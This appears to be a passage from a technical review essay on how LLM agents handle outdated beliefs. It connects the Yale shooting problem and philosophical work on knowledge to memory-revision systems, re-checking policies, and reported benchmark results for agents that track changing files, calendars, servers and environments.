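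Upreti and colleagues propose a standard that fits this case well. A system should keep asserting what it has asserted unless new information gives it reason not to, and it should detect any contradictions that new information creates. The agent that had no sign of the stop meets this standard even though its belief is false, but the agent that had the two lines about memory and process size does not.

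Philosophers have discussed almost the same situation. Vogel (1990), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, imagines that you parked your car a few hours ago on a side street in a big city and clearly remember where. Most people would say you know where it is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars every day, and many people would deny that you know yours isn't one of them. If the car is where you left it, nobody has stolen it and driven it away, so the example seems to violate the *closure principle*, which holds roughly that if you know something, you also know whatever you recognize as following from it. Vogel defends the principle against such examples.

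He compares the belief that nobody has stolen the car with the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. The ticket will very probably lose, but any reason for thinking so applies equally to the winning ticket. Likewise, the agent's reason for thinking that its server is running applies equally to the one server in a thousand that has stopped.

Under a stricter standard, an agent knows the server is running only if it would not believe this if the server had stopped. Robert Nozick proposed a condition of this kind, called *sensitivity*. The agent fails it even when the server is still running, because it would have believed the same thing if the server had stopped unseen. The condition therefore doesn't separate careless agents from careful ones that haven't checked. It may also be too strict. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* gives Vogel's example of a glass of lemonade left on a patio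 for four hours in 95°F heat. You know that the ice has melted, although you would believe the same if someone had moved the glass to the fridge without telling you.

In another of Alspector-Kelly's examples, a couple read a train timetable, and the wife goes for coffee. While she is away, her husband asks the ticket agent whether the schedule has changed and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, though she hasn't checked for changes. Had the schedule changed, he would presumably say that she didn't know, even though she had done nothing differently. Two language-model agents with identical logs can also differ in what they know, even if they reason the same way, because one server is still running and the other has stopped.

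An evaluation that counts only false beliefs will therefore penalize some agents and reward others because of luck. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by asking people whether the agent should have looked again, regardless of what it would have found. A stale belief is clearly the agent's fault when its log already contained enough evidence to overturn the belief. Otherwise, the agent is at fault only if it had a reason to look again, such as knowing that servers on this machine often crash, and decided not to.

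### What would a Yale-type error look like?

An agent would make a true Yale-type error if it rejected an expected effect by assuming that an unreported event had intervened. For example, if it were told that the server started, the tests ran and the request went out, it would answer that the job is still queued because the server must have stopped during the tests.

Checking the server before sending the request would not be such an error, since an agent can think the server is unlikely to have stopped and still want to make sure. Saying that the outcome is uncertain is harder to classify. Circumscription reaches a similar conclusion, but that answer may be reasonable if servers often crash or the wait is very long. A test therefore needs a short wait and a server known to be reliable.

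A suitable experiment would give a model many short logs with this structure and ask, for each one, whether the server was running when the request arrived and whether the job is done. In logs with no sign that the server stopped, the pairs of answers would mean the following.

| Server running? | Job done? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Intended answer |
| No | No | Possible Yale-type error |
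| Yes | No | The model missed the effect of the request |
| No | Yes | The answers contradict each other |
| Can't tell | Can't tell | Indecision, as in the 1986 logics |

The model should then explain its answers, so that the researchers can see whether it assumed an unreported event or misread the log. Asking whether something stopped the server would suggest that something had. Even a statement that nothing else happened might suggest this, much as Schubert's tautology made people doubt the Yale story, so the experiment should include versions with and without that statement.

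A control version would leave out the rule connecting the server to the job and end with an action that doesn't depend on the server. Without the shooting axiom, the Yale axioms imply that the gun stays loaded, because unloading it no longer avoids an exception elsewhere. If invented server stops are equally common in both versions, the model probably just has a general bias toward predicting them. A Yale-type error would make them more common in the version where the server's state affects the job. The researchers could also vary the order of the questions, since the unwanted history in the Yale problem comes from reasoning backwards from the end.

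The same set should include logs that report a stop, so that it measures both invented and missed changes on matching material. For these logs, an answer of "yes" to both questions would show that the model had failed to account for the report. Detecting rare errors would require a fairly large sample. If a model invented a stop in 2 percent of independent stories, 200 stories would include at least one case with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If 300 stories produced no invented stops, the true rate would be below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

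No published experiment of this kind has been found, but several studies include parts of it. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested whether models assume that people finish what they start. A reader who knows only that a carpenter was building a gazebo can't tell whether he finished it. Six of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered that the action was complete in at least 94 percent of such cases, and the seventh did so in 53 percent. Even when the text reported an interruption, such as a storm that destroyed the frame, the models still said the action was complete in 46 to 75 percent of cases. This is nearly the opposite of a Yale-type error, because the models accepted an expected outcome despite a reported obstacle.

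Ma and Miyao's results also suggest that correcting this tendency can go too far. When they explained the relevant grammar in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of assumed completions fell from 53 to 9 percent, but its accuracy on statements that do follow, such as that athletes who were running on a track ran on it, also fell, from 97 to 72 percent. The models are small and the task concerns single sentences, so agents that use larger models and read long logs may behave differently.

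*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of cells, exact rules and a complete list of events, and asked for the final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95 percent of cases after one event but only 13 percent after 64, so a model can lose track of the world even when nothing is hidden from it. The benchmark scores errors separately for cells that should have changed and cells that should have kept their original value. A Yale-type test needs a similar distinction for the state of the server itself. A model that invents a server stop and one that misses a real stop will both also give a wrong answer about the job, so a single total would mix the two errors.

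The closest example to a Yale-type error is in *ProRAC*, where a language model sometimed added preconditions and concluded that a possible action was impossible. As in the unwanted Yale history, an expected effect is rejected without evidence, but here the model invents a requirement instead of an event. The prompt in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* also includes the instruction to "filter out spurious changes", which suggests that unfounded changes are a practical concern when language models predict what happens next. Neither case shows a model assuming a hidden event to keep some other fact unchanged.

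## Which logical repairs carry over to agents with tools and memory?

The logical repairs to the Yale shooting problem keep a reasoner from inventing changes. An agent with an outdated belief has missed a real change, so a repair helps it only if it also makes changes easier to notice or handle. Rules about what stays the same help little with this. Records of what can change a fact, and of what else depends on that fact, help more, provided that someone can fill them in.

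### Writing down what stays the same

WorldEvolver, the system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, learns frame axioms from its own wrong predictions of what the agent will observe next. After each action, it breaks the prediction and the real observation into triples such as (fridge 1, is, open) and compares them. If they differ, a language model looks for a general rule that explains the mistake, such as "Examining an object does not move it." WorldEvolver then adds the rule to the frame axioms in the prompt.

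WorldEvolver has a second memory, which stores whole steps: what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. For each new action, it retrieves the five stored steps whose actions have the most similar wording. The researchers removed each memory in turn and measured the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the next observation, both in the household tasks of ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

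| Model and environment | Neither memory | Rules only | Past steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 3.6 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 0.4 | 2.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 1.6 | 2.0 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ScienceWorld | 0.6 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 2.7 | 6.7 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 7.6 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

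Most of the improvement comes from the past steps. Adding the rules to them gained 0.1 to 16.9 points. The rules probably do little alone because they only exclude outcomes, and the model can't learn what is in a drawer from a list of things that stay the same. Better predictions didn't reliably lead to better plans. With GPT-5.4-mini, the full system beat the same agent without a world model in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four.

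Such rules don't help with stale beliefs and may make them worse. The prompt that produces them covers only facts that the model predicted would change but that stayed the same, so a change the model failed to predict yields no rule. Suppose the list contains the true rule "answering an email does not move an appointment", and the other party moves the appointment from the café to the library while the assistant is answering an email. If the rule has any effect, it makes the model more likely to predict that the calendar will still list the café.

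If the assistant does see the new location, the comparison counts slightly against the rule, even though the rule is true and somebody else moved the appointment. Each rule starts with a score of 1. With n rules in memory, each later comparison adds or subtracts 1/n, and a rule leaves the prompt only when its score falls to 0. With 20 rules, that takes 20 more contradictions than confirmations, which is unlikely if appointments seldom move. The experiments did not test this, because no other person or program interfered with the agent's environment.

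### Listing what can change a fact

Schubert's explanation closure axioms list every possible cause of a change. An agent's counterpart would be a record, kept with each stored item, of the users, processes and tools that can alter it. For some of the facts in earlier examples, it might look like this:

| Stored item | What can change it | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the appointment | The user, the other party, the café's booking system | Edits to the calendar entry |
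| Threshold for free shipping | Anyone who can write to the configuration file | The contents of the file |
| Radius of the Earth | Nothing relevant | Nothing |

If the agent knows that none of the listed causes has occurred, it can keep using the old reading. If it knows that one has occurred, it can tell which readings to distrust.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, similarly proposes that each stored item carry its origin, the users and tools it applies to, and one of four classes: revisable, supersede-only, decaying or locked. However, these classes limit only what may happen to the record, so a fact can change while its record stays locked.

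Liu and colleagues built a working version for files, called Concord. When the agent reads part of a file, Concord records the file, the lines read and a fingerprint of their contents. It then monitors the tool that makes edits. If a small edit overlaps those lines, Concord corrects the old text in the agent's context. If a large edit overlaps them, Concord removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again. The log therefore no longer preserves every observation word for word.

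In each of the 40 tasks, the file changes as soon as the agent has read it. The table shows how many tasks ended with the right answer.

| Model | No help | Alert that the file changed | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 40 |

These perfect scores come from a setting where the list of causes is effectively complete. The prototype tracks only edits made through one patching tool. If somebody changed the file with another program, the old reading would stay in the context without warning.

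Outside such a setting, nobody can complete the list. A calendar's permission settings can list everyone who can edit the entry, but not everything that can move the meeting. The two parties may agree on a new place by phone, or a burst pipe may close the café. Unlike Schubert's observer in the room with the gun, an agent that uses a shared web service can't see everything that happens.

An incomplete list is still useful because an event on it gives the agent a reason to distrust the old value. The value may be outdated even if no listed event has occurred.

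### Withdrawing what depended on it

Concord corrects an observation but not any summary, plan or decision that the agent based on it. *Truth maintenance*, a method from classical AI, addresses this by storing the premises of each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when a premise fails. *PACMI* (2026) applies the method to agents' notes and traces it to a system that Jon Doyle described in 1979.

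*STALE* presents CUPMem, a prototype that responds to new evidence by asking a language model which old entries it undermines. CUPMem does not store premises, so when the user who cycled along the canal in Leeds mentions having a flat in Bristol, the model would have to judge whether that undermines the entry about cycling.

1. *Extract.* The model picks out what the new conversation implies about the user's present situation, here that the user lives in Bristol. It files this under a slot such as "current base location". The store has ten broad areas of life, divided into slots, and some slots normally hold only one current value.
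2. *Search.* The program collects old entries that the news might affect. These come from the same area, from areas that the model expects a move to affect, such as transport, and in limited numbers from anywhere else.
3. *Judge.* For each of these entries, the model chooses keep, stale, replace or unknown. Bristol replaces Leeds. The canal ride becomes stale, and since the user hasn't mentioned a new way of getting to work, the program marks the current commute as unknown.
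4. *Answer.* When a question comes in, the program works out what it presupposes and checks this against the marks. Stale entries remain available as history, but only active ones may support the answer.

A preference for minimal change would keep the canal ride until something replaced it. CUPMem can instead mark an old belief "unknown" without having a new one.

It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on the benchmark from 8.7 to 68.0 percent:

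| Type of query | GPT-4o-mini alone | With CUPMem |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the change: direct | 30.0 | 91.0 |
| Recognise the change: spreading | 9.5 | 89.0 |
| Reject the outdated premise: direct | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Reject the outdated premise: spreading | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Act on the new state: direct | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Act on the new state: spreading | 1.5 | 43.0 |

The scores for acting are much better than before but still low. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71 and 55 percent on the same queries without a memory system. One possible cause is that the program has to work out that the user's home is relevant, because a question about Saturday plans mentions neither Leeds nor Bristol. The weak language model may also hold the scores down. All the published CUPMem scores use GPT-4o-mini, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes.

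The automatic grader was slightly strict here. In a check on answers from two other models, it rejected 7 of the 42 action answers that people had accepted. Correcting for that rejection rate would raise the 32 percent figure to about 38 percent.

CUPMem's slots cover a person's home, health, work, money and similar matters. The team fixed them before testing, without using the test cases, but the benchmark's questions cover the same parts of life. The results don't show how well this would work for files or servers, where somebody would first have to write different slots.

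Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, stay closer to Doyle's design. Their agent publishes software, data and other items for a user. It is supposed to check each item first, but it can skip the check if its notes already contain a passing verdict. An item v passes if nothing is wrong with v itself and every item it rests on passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

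In their example, a library uses a model signed with a certain key. The library passes its check in the first session. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice that the key has been revoked. Later still, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The request names only the library, and a search for notes about the library doesn't find the notice because it mentions only the key.

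The Tether system records what each verdict depends on when the agent reaches it, because the relevant facts are usually in view at that moment. Before each later request, it follows these links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on no longer holds, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and has to check again.

An agent with ordinary notes published 62 percent of the items that failed because of something they depended on. Even when it could see all its notes, it published 25 percent. With Tether, it published 0.3 percent and needed 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that checks everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32 percent more checks than Tether.

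For those results, the user had stated what depended on what in the same session as the verdict. When this information came in a separate session, the agent with Tether published between 9.4 and 22.1 percent of the failing items.

Other systems get their links differently. *PACMI* takes them from annotations in its benchmark and leaves inferring them from text to future work. Xiong and colleagues have a model propose conflicts broadly and then check each one against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about trains should not cancel an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination should cancel recommendations for the old one. They don't guarantee that the first step finds every dependency. An agent can also mistakenly drop beliefs that are still true, as *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) points out.

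### Letting the newest entry win

When two notes give different values for the same fact, the agent can take the newer one. In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had a language model extract the candidate answers from a list of numbered statements, then used program code to pick the answer from the highest-numbered statement. On questions about a single fact, GPT-4o-mini answered 78.0 percent correctly this way and GPT-4o 94.8 percent.

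In a matched comparison, the new method scored an average of 10.8 points higher than one that left the choice to the model. But the two methods also differed in their prompts and output formats. When the extraction step was held constant, moving only the final choice from the model to code added 2 points on average and nothing in the longest histories. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the relevant statements in one step and choosing among them in another.

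*Contract Memory Compiler* (2026) removes outdated statements before selecting evidence. On single facts it scored 97.25 percent, about the same as a plain keyword search over the current facts, which scored 97.5 percent. On questions that require a chain of facts, such as from an athlete to a position, then to a sport, then to the sport's country of origin, the compiler scored 78.25 percent and the keyword search 20.75 percent. Removing outdated statements was enough for looking up one fact, but longer questions also required following the links between facts.

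The rule assumes that the newest entry is the right one. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a similar rule and warns that it applies an order but does not establish what is true. *MoM* (2026) tests a case where no order is available. Two reports place an object in different locations, with no sign of which is more recent or reliable, and a later check settles the matter. A store in which the last entry wins gives one confident answer, which is right half the time. A store that kept both reports and marked them as contested showed the conflict in every query before the check, and 97.9 percent of answers after the check were correct. With the raw notes, the model usually identified the conflict, but only 57.1 percent of its answers after the check were correct.

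Entries can also arrive in a different order from the events they describe. If the assistant opens yesterday's copy of the calendar this morning, it gets a new entry with an old location. Likewise, a user who mentions having lived in York in 2019 is not reporting a move. Dated beliefs like those in Pollock's program avoid treating such old information as current, because the program compares the times the entries describe. On a small set of questions about ordinary conversations, choosing by timestamp gave 26 correct answers out of 45 and leaving the choice to the model gave 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

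A freshness rule also doesn't update entries that depended on the outdated one. "Lives in Bristol" can replace "lives in Leeds", but the canal ride stays in memory because there is no newer entry about cycling to replace it.

### Changing the rules themselves

Sometimes the environment's response to an action changes. Suppose a server used to process a job when it received a request, but now requires a login first. The agent may know the server's current state perfectly and still be wrong about what a request will do. In the logical theories, this would be an outdated effect axiom rather than an outdated fluent.

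Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, keep these two kinds of belief apart. One record describes the current situation, such as where objects are, and the program clears it after each task. The other holds lasting rules of the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

If condition C holds, action A has the observable result Y. The shooting axiom has the same form.

The program can propose a rule after a surprising result, but the agent can't rely on it yet. In most of the experiments, a rule first needed support from at least two tasks and two different sets of objects. Later counterexamples can narrow, suspend, or retire the rule, and the language model itself stays the same throughout.

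The most relevant test takes place in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent has to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. For 20 episodes only the blue key opens the door, and then, without notice, only the green one does. A red key matches the door's colour but never works. Two of the three versions add further unexpected conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes before and after the switch for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. The "fixed model" has no learned rules.

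| Version | Fixed model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 1.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |
| Simpler control version | 48.3 → 50.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 83.3 → 78.3 |

After the switch, the blue key fails, so the agent drops its rule about the key and tries other actions until it has evidence for a new rule. In the first version, EvoBelief did better after the switch than before, probably because it had spent many early episodes learning about the box and those rules remained true. On layouts the researchers had set aside for the two harder versions, it succeeded in 69.6 percent of episodes, compared with 1.3 percent for the fixed model.

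The comparison with WorldEvolver provides only limited evidence about outdated rules. WorldEvolver rarely succeeded in the harder versions even before the key changed, so its success rate had little room to fall.

EvoBelief also helped where the rules stayed the same. It raised GPT-5.4's success rate on ALFWorld from 44.8 to 76.1 percent. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the agent had to find a numerical law from its own measurements. With EvoBelief, it completed 83.3 percent of the standard tasks and 58.3 percent of the harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

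A wrong key fails immediately and visibly, but an assistant that sends the old directions gets no such signal, so it has no evidence against its belief. Requiring repeated support also works better for lasting changes than for single events. If another user stops the server once and the agent's record still lists it as running, the failed request could count against a rule that is still true. Wang and colleagues add that environments with random effects would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

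### Dating a change that nobody saw

Chronological minimization suits these agents least of the repairs, because it places an unseen change as late as possible. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the file changed right after the agent had read it, which is nearly the earliest possible moment.

The time of a change matters if the agent acted between its last reading of the old value and its first reading of the new one. Suppose it reads at 9:00 that free shipping starts at 100, refuses free shipping to orders of 60 at 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30, and finds at 9:40 that the threshold is now 50. If the threshold changed as late as possible, all three refusals were correct and the agent has nothing to correct. If it changed just after 9:00, all three were wrong. If the change was equally likely at every moment in those 40 minutes, the probabilities that the refusals were wrong are 10/40, 20/40 and 30/40,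 so the expected number of mistakes is 1.5.

Ordinary circumscription leaves open when the threshold changed, as it did with the theft of the car, so an agent that followed it would treat all three refusals as doubtful. The agent can often resolve that doubt. If the file has a version history, the agent can look up the date of the change and reverse only the refusals that came afterwards.

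## When should an agent look again, and how can it act safely on an old observation?

Hanks and McDermott conceded that after several years nobody should still assume the gun is loaded. Their axioms couldn't express this, because in their simple notion of persistence a fact stays true forever unless a contradictory fact ends it. An agent that has used all the evidence in its log has a similar problem. It can't learn that an appointment has moved by repairing its logic, so it has to decide how long to trust its old reading and when to use an action to check again (*probing*).

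### Facts with a lifetime

*A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982), published four years before the Yale paper, gives each persisting fact a lifetime. A boulder stays where it is for scores of years, a sleeping cat for minutes, and a cat that is awake for seconds. During the lifetime, McDermott's rule works like the persistence default. Afterward, "we simply lose information", and the reasoner assumes neither that the fact still holds nor that it has stopped holding.

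McDermott gave a hot stove a lifetime of 24 hours, because by then somebody will have turned it off or the house will have burned down. Several colleagues suggested dropping the lifetimes, since a burner that nobody touches will stay on longer than a day. He kept them because people often lose track of a system when their last observation of it is too old.

McDermott also noticed that a rule about how long facts last can extend a belief indefinitely. Suppose the rule is that a cat on the mat at any moment will still be there ten minutes later. From one sighting, the reasoner concludes that the cat will be there in ten minutes, then applies the rule to that conclusion, and so on. McDermott avoided this by starting the belief's lifetime at the observation, so that conclusions drawn from the observation can't renew that lifetime. An agent can make the same mistake if it copies its notes into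 a new file after every session and stamps them with the current date. The café entry then looks a day old, although nobody has opened the calendar for a month.

### Doubt that grows with time

When a belief has a lifetime, confidence in it drops suddenly from full to none. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, wanted to base expectations on statistics instead. They pointed out that an agent may have to believe that a fact persists indefinitely just because it can't infer with certainty what ended it. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, illustrate this with a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. It is easy to predict that the newspaper will be gone the next time he takes that train, but hard to predict who will remove it or when.

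They replaced the single default with a *survivor function* for each kind of fact, which gives the probability that the fact still holds after a given time. In their example, a robot foreman directs the loading of trucks, and the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes. If each value is 95 percent of the one before, a truck seen at noon is still there at one o'clock with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The probability falls below one half after about three hours and 23 minutes. Boutilier's surprise ranks couldn't represent this gradual decline.

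The robot can learn these functions only by looking again to see how long things last. Suppose it has timed 20 trucks and the shortest wait was ten minutes. The estimated probability that a truck is still there stays at 1 for ten minutes, then drops by 1/20 at each recorded departure time. A sudden large drop suggests that the robot's rules leave something out, such as an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes. A check can be useful even if it finds nothing new, because it helps the robot learn how quickly things change.

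Pollock argued that an agent can't learn everything about stability in this way. To find out whether an object has kept its colour, the agent must recognize it as the same object, which it does by relying on other visible properties that haven't changed. The agent therefore needs a built-in presumption that such properties are stable, which it can refine through experience.

His program OSCAR gives this presumption a strength that fades. Let ρ be the probability that a fact true at one moment is still true at the next. After Δt moments, the probability that the fact holds is

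½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½

and the strength of the reason to believe it is (2ρ − 1)^Δt. The probability approaches ½ instead of 0 because the fact may have become false and then true again. One can derive the formula by assuming that a false fact becomes true with the same probability, 1 − ρ, as a true fact becomes false. This may suit a light that people switch on and off, but it is too generous to the café appointment, which is unlikely to return to the café once it has moved.

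Because reasons based on observations weaken with time, new observations can outweigh old ones. In one of Pollock's test runs, an object called Fred looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30. By time 50, the strength of the reason for "red" has faded to 0.904 and that of the reason for "blue" to 0.960, so OSCAR concludes that Fred is blue at time 50.

Pollock found that such a rule can't apply to every statement. If the appointment is at the café, it is also "at the café or at the zoo". Suppose the agent later learns that the appointment is no longer at the café. If "at the café or at the zoo" persisted as an independent fact, the agent would conclude that the appointment is at the zoo. Pollock excludes such combinations from the rule but has no general theory of which statements to exclude.

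### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple model combines the age of an observation with what is at stake. Suppose changes to a fact arrive at random at a constant average rate r. The probability that none has occurred in the time t since the last reading is exp(−rt). Acting on a changed value costs the agent L, while checking first costs c and prevents that loss. A check is then worth its cost if

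(1 − exp(−rt))L > c

Solving for the age of the observation gives

t > −ln(1 − c/L) / r

With r = 0.02 per minute, L = 10 and c = 1, the agent should check once the observation is more than 50 × 0.105 ≈ 5.3 minutes old. At that age, the probability of a change has reached 10 percent, which is c/L. Other values give very different answers:

| Changes per minute | Loss | Cost of a check | Check after |
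|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 minutes |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 35 minutes |
| 0.0002 | 10 | 1 | 8.8 hours |

If a check costs as much as the loss it could prevent, it is never worthwhile.

The model assumes that a check always reveals the current value. If reopening the calendar sometimes brings up yesterday's copy, a check finds only a share q of the changes, and the left side of the inequality becomes q(1 − exp(−rt))L. With q = 0.5, the agent in the worked example should wait about 11 minutes before checking, instead of 5.3. If q is 0.1 or less, it should look for a better source instead of checking this one.

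The agent also has to know the rate, and the rate has to be constant, but appointments probably move more often in the last few hours before they start, and trucks leave when the factory closes. An agent that estimates the rate by looking once a day will miss any change that somebody reverses before the next look, so its estimate will be too low. The model also treats each check as serving one action, although one check may serve several.

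A language model may not apply the formula reliably even with good values for r, L and c, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested made little use of elapsed time. The program that runs the agent can do the calculation instead.

### Choosing what to check

An agent usually holds many beliefs and has time to check only a few. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe that ranks an agent's beliefs before each action:

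priority = importance + relevance + staleness + uncertainty

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Importance measures how much the fact matters for the whole task, and relevance measures how closely the next action depends on it. Staleness grows with the estimated number of steps since the last check and reaches 1 after ten steps. Uncertainty is 1 minus the language model's reported confidence. If the fact with the highest priority passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent uses one step to read that fact's true value and then makes a new plan.

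Because the score adds its terms, a fact the agent has just read can get the same priority as one it hasn't checked for ten steps. If the model is fully confident of both facts, the first gets a priority of 2 with full importance and relevance, and the second gets 2 with half as much of each. In the cost formula, a fresh reading has almost no chance of being out of date, so checking it again has almost no value, however important the fact is. The score also lacks the formula's rate of change, so it treats observations of a boulder and a waking cat as going stale at the same speed.

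Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds and measured the share of tracked facts that the agent had right at the end.

| Facts tracked | EnvProbe | Checks at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Tool dependencies | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| Spatial state, such as object locations and open routes | 0.341 | 0.303 |

Even with EnvProbe, the agent was wrong about most facts. The smaller gain, on spatial facts, is more relevant to stale beliefs because those facts could change independently of the agent's actions. Facts about tools could change through the agent's own actions, so it could use its history as some guide to them.

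The larger gain needs confirmation. By the paper's count, none of EnvProbe's checks on tool dependencies corrected a wrong belief. If that count were right, corrections couldn't explain the gain in accuracy. Song and Cai attribute the count to limitations in how they scored those facts and treat it as diagnostic only.

The model's reported uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs to check. On tool dependencies, removing it from the score raised accuracy from 0.431 to 0.488, and using importance and relevance alone gave 0.491. Accuracy fell to 0.271 without importance and to 0.310 without relevance. An agent that checks only what it is unsure of can't find errors it is confident about. Stale beliefs are likely to be among those errors, since the old reading was correct and the log contains no evidence against it.

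Better beliefs did not always lead to better results. Removing uncertainty from the score cut task success from 20.5 to 8.2 percent, even though it raised accuracy. Song and Cai explain this as a conflict between checking and acting, and they derive a limit on the probability of success:

P(success) ≤ η(H − P)/K

Here H is the number of steps available, P the number used for checks, K the number of effective actions the task requires, and η the highest probability that any one action is effective. Suppose a task allows 20 steps and requires ten effective actions, and each action has at most an even chance of being effective. With eight checks, the probability of success is at most 0.5 × 12/10, or 60 percent. Checks can make up for the steps they use only if they make the remaining actions more effective.

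On spatial state, an agent that never checked anything had an accuracy of 0.387, higher than EnvProbe's 0.341. Checking could lower accuracy, because each check replaces a task action, which would also have given the agent feedback about the world. But the two figures may come from different samples. The 0.387 comes from a comparison in which a policy that checks wherever the model's reported confidence is lowest scored 0.352. In another comparison on spatial state, the same policy scored 0.303, and Song and Cai don't explain the difference.

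That policy can serve as a rough common reference. Never checking beat it by 0.035, and EnvProbe beat the policy's lower score by 0.038, so EnvProbe and never checking may be about equally good. Only a comparison of both on the same runs could settle this. The current spatial results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that probing substantially improves accuracy over not probing.

### Re-testing a memory after a surprise

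Another approach is to check a memory only when something contradicts it. In *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), each memory records a situation, an action and its outcome. After the agent acts, the program compares the result with earlier results of the same action in the same situation. If enough results in a row were rare or absent before, the program repeats the action to collect current results, then replaces the old records with them.

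If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. If results vary, Yin and Du give a number of repetitions that is sufficient:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

K is the number of possible results, ε is the total error allowed in their estimated probabilities, and δ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds ε. With two possible results, an allowed error of 0.2 and a 5 percent risk, the formula gives 220 repetitions. An agent could run that many in a simulation, but hardly with a booking service.

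In one test, researchers changed a simulated shopping site after a GPT-4o agent had built up memories of using it. With ordinary memory, the agent's success rate fell from 85 percent to 0. With GLOVE, it stayed at 85 percent after that change and was 95 percent after another change. Each figure comes from only 20 rounds.

Yin and Du also found that a stale belief can keep an agent from making the observation that would correct it. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. After one change to the grid, moving down led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. After a second change, moving down was safe again. An agent that always trusted its newest record never moved down in 381 actions, so it didn't discover the second change, and it failed in all 20 episodes. With GLOVE, the agent succeeded in 15 of 20. When every method had 310 interactions after the first change,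 GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best of six simpler methods succeeded 18 times.

An assistant whose notes wrongly list a booking site as out of service could get stuck in the same way. Because it would never visit the site, it would never see evidence against the note, so waiting for a surprise isn't enough. Under the cost formula, a check is worthwhile here only if L includes the benefits the agent is missing. Yin and Du report that GLOVE tests suspect records even when the agent avoids the action concerned. This goes beyond their basic algorithm, which begins with an action the agent has just taken.

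Repeating an action is unsafe if the action is a payment or a message. In those cases, GLOVE can instead stop using the contradicted memory and wait for evidence from the agent's ordinary work. In FrozenLake, this version recovered from the two changes by episodes 32 and 54, while the version that could repeat actions recovered by episodes 26 and 45. Neither version would have helped the colleague at the café, because the first surprise would have come after the assistant sent the directions.

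### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

The *Belief-State Engine* of Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, removes the log from the model's view. A separate program assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and the language model receives only those probabilities. The program updates them after each action in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed:

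b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. The program then corrects the prediction using what the agent has observed.

The prediction step can represent unobserved changes. Suppose T gives a running server a 2 percent chance of stopping in any minute, after which it stays down. Five minutes after the last reading, the program would calculate the probability that the server is still running as 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. Dean and Kanazawa described the same gradual decay, and it doesn't depend on a language model keeping track of elapsed time.

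The published experiments don't test this use, because the hidden state never changed on its own. In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe yields an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. GPT-4o with the engine listened again 1.45 times on average and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. Without the engine, it opened a door without listening again and was right in 32 of 40. Having it keep a description of its beliefs in ordinary language gave the same result.

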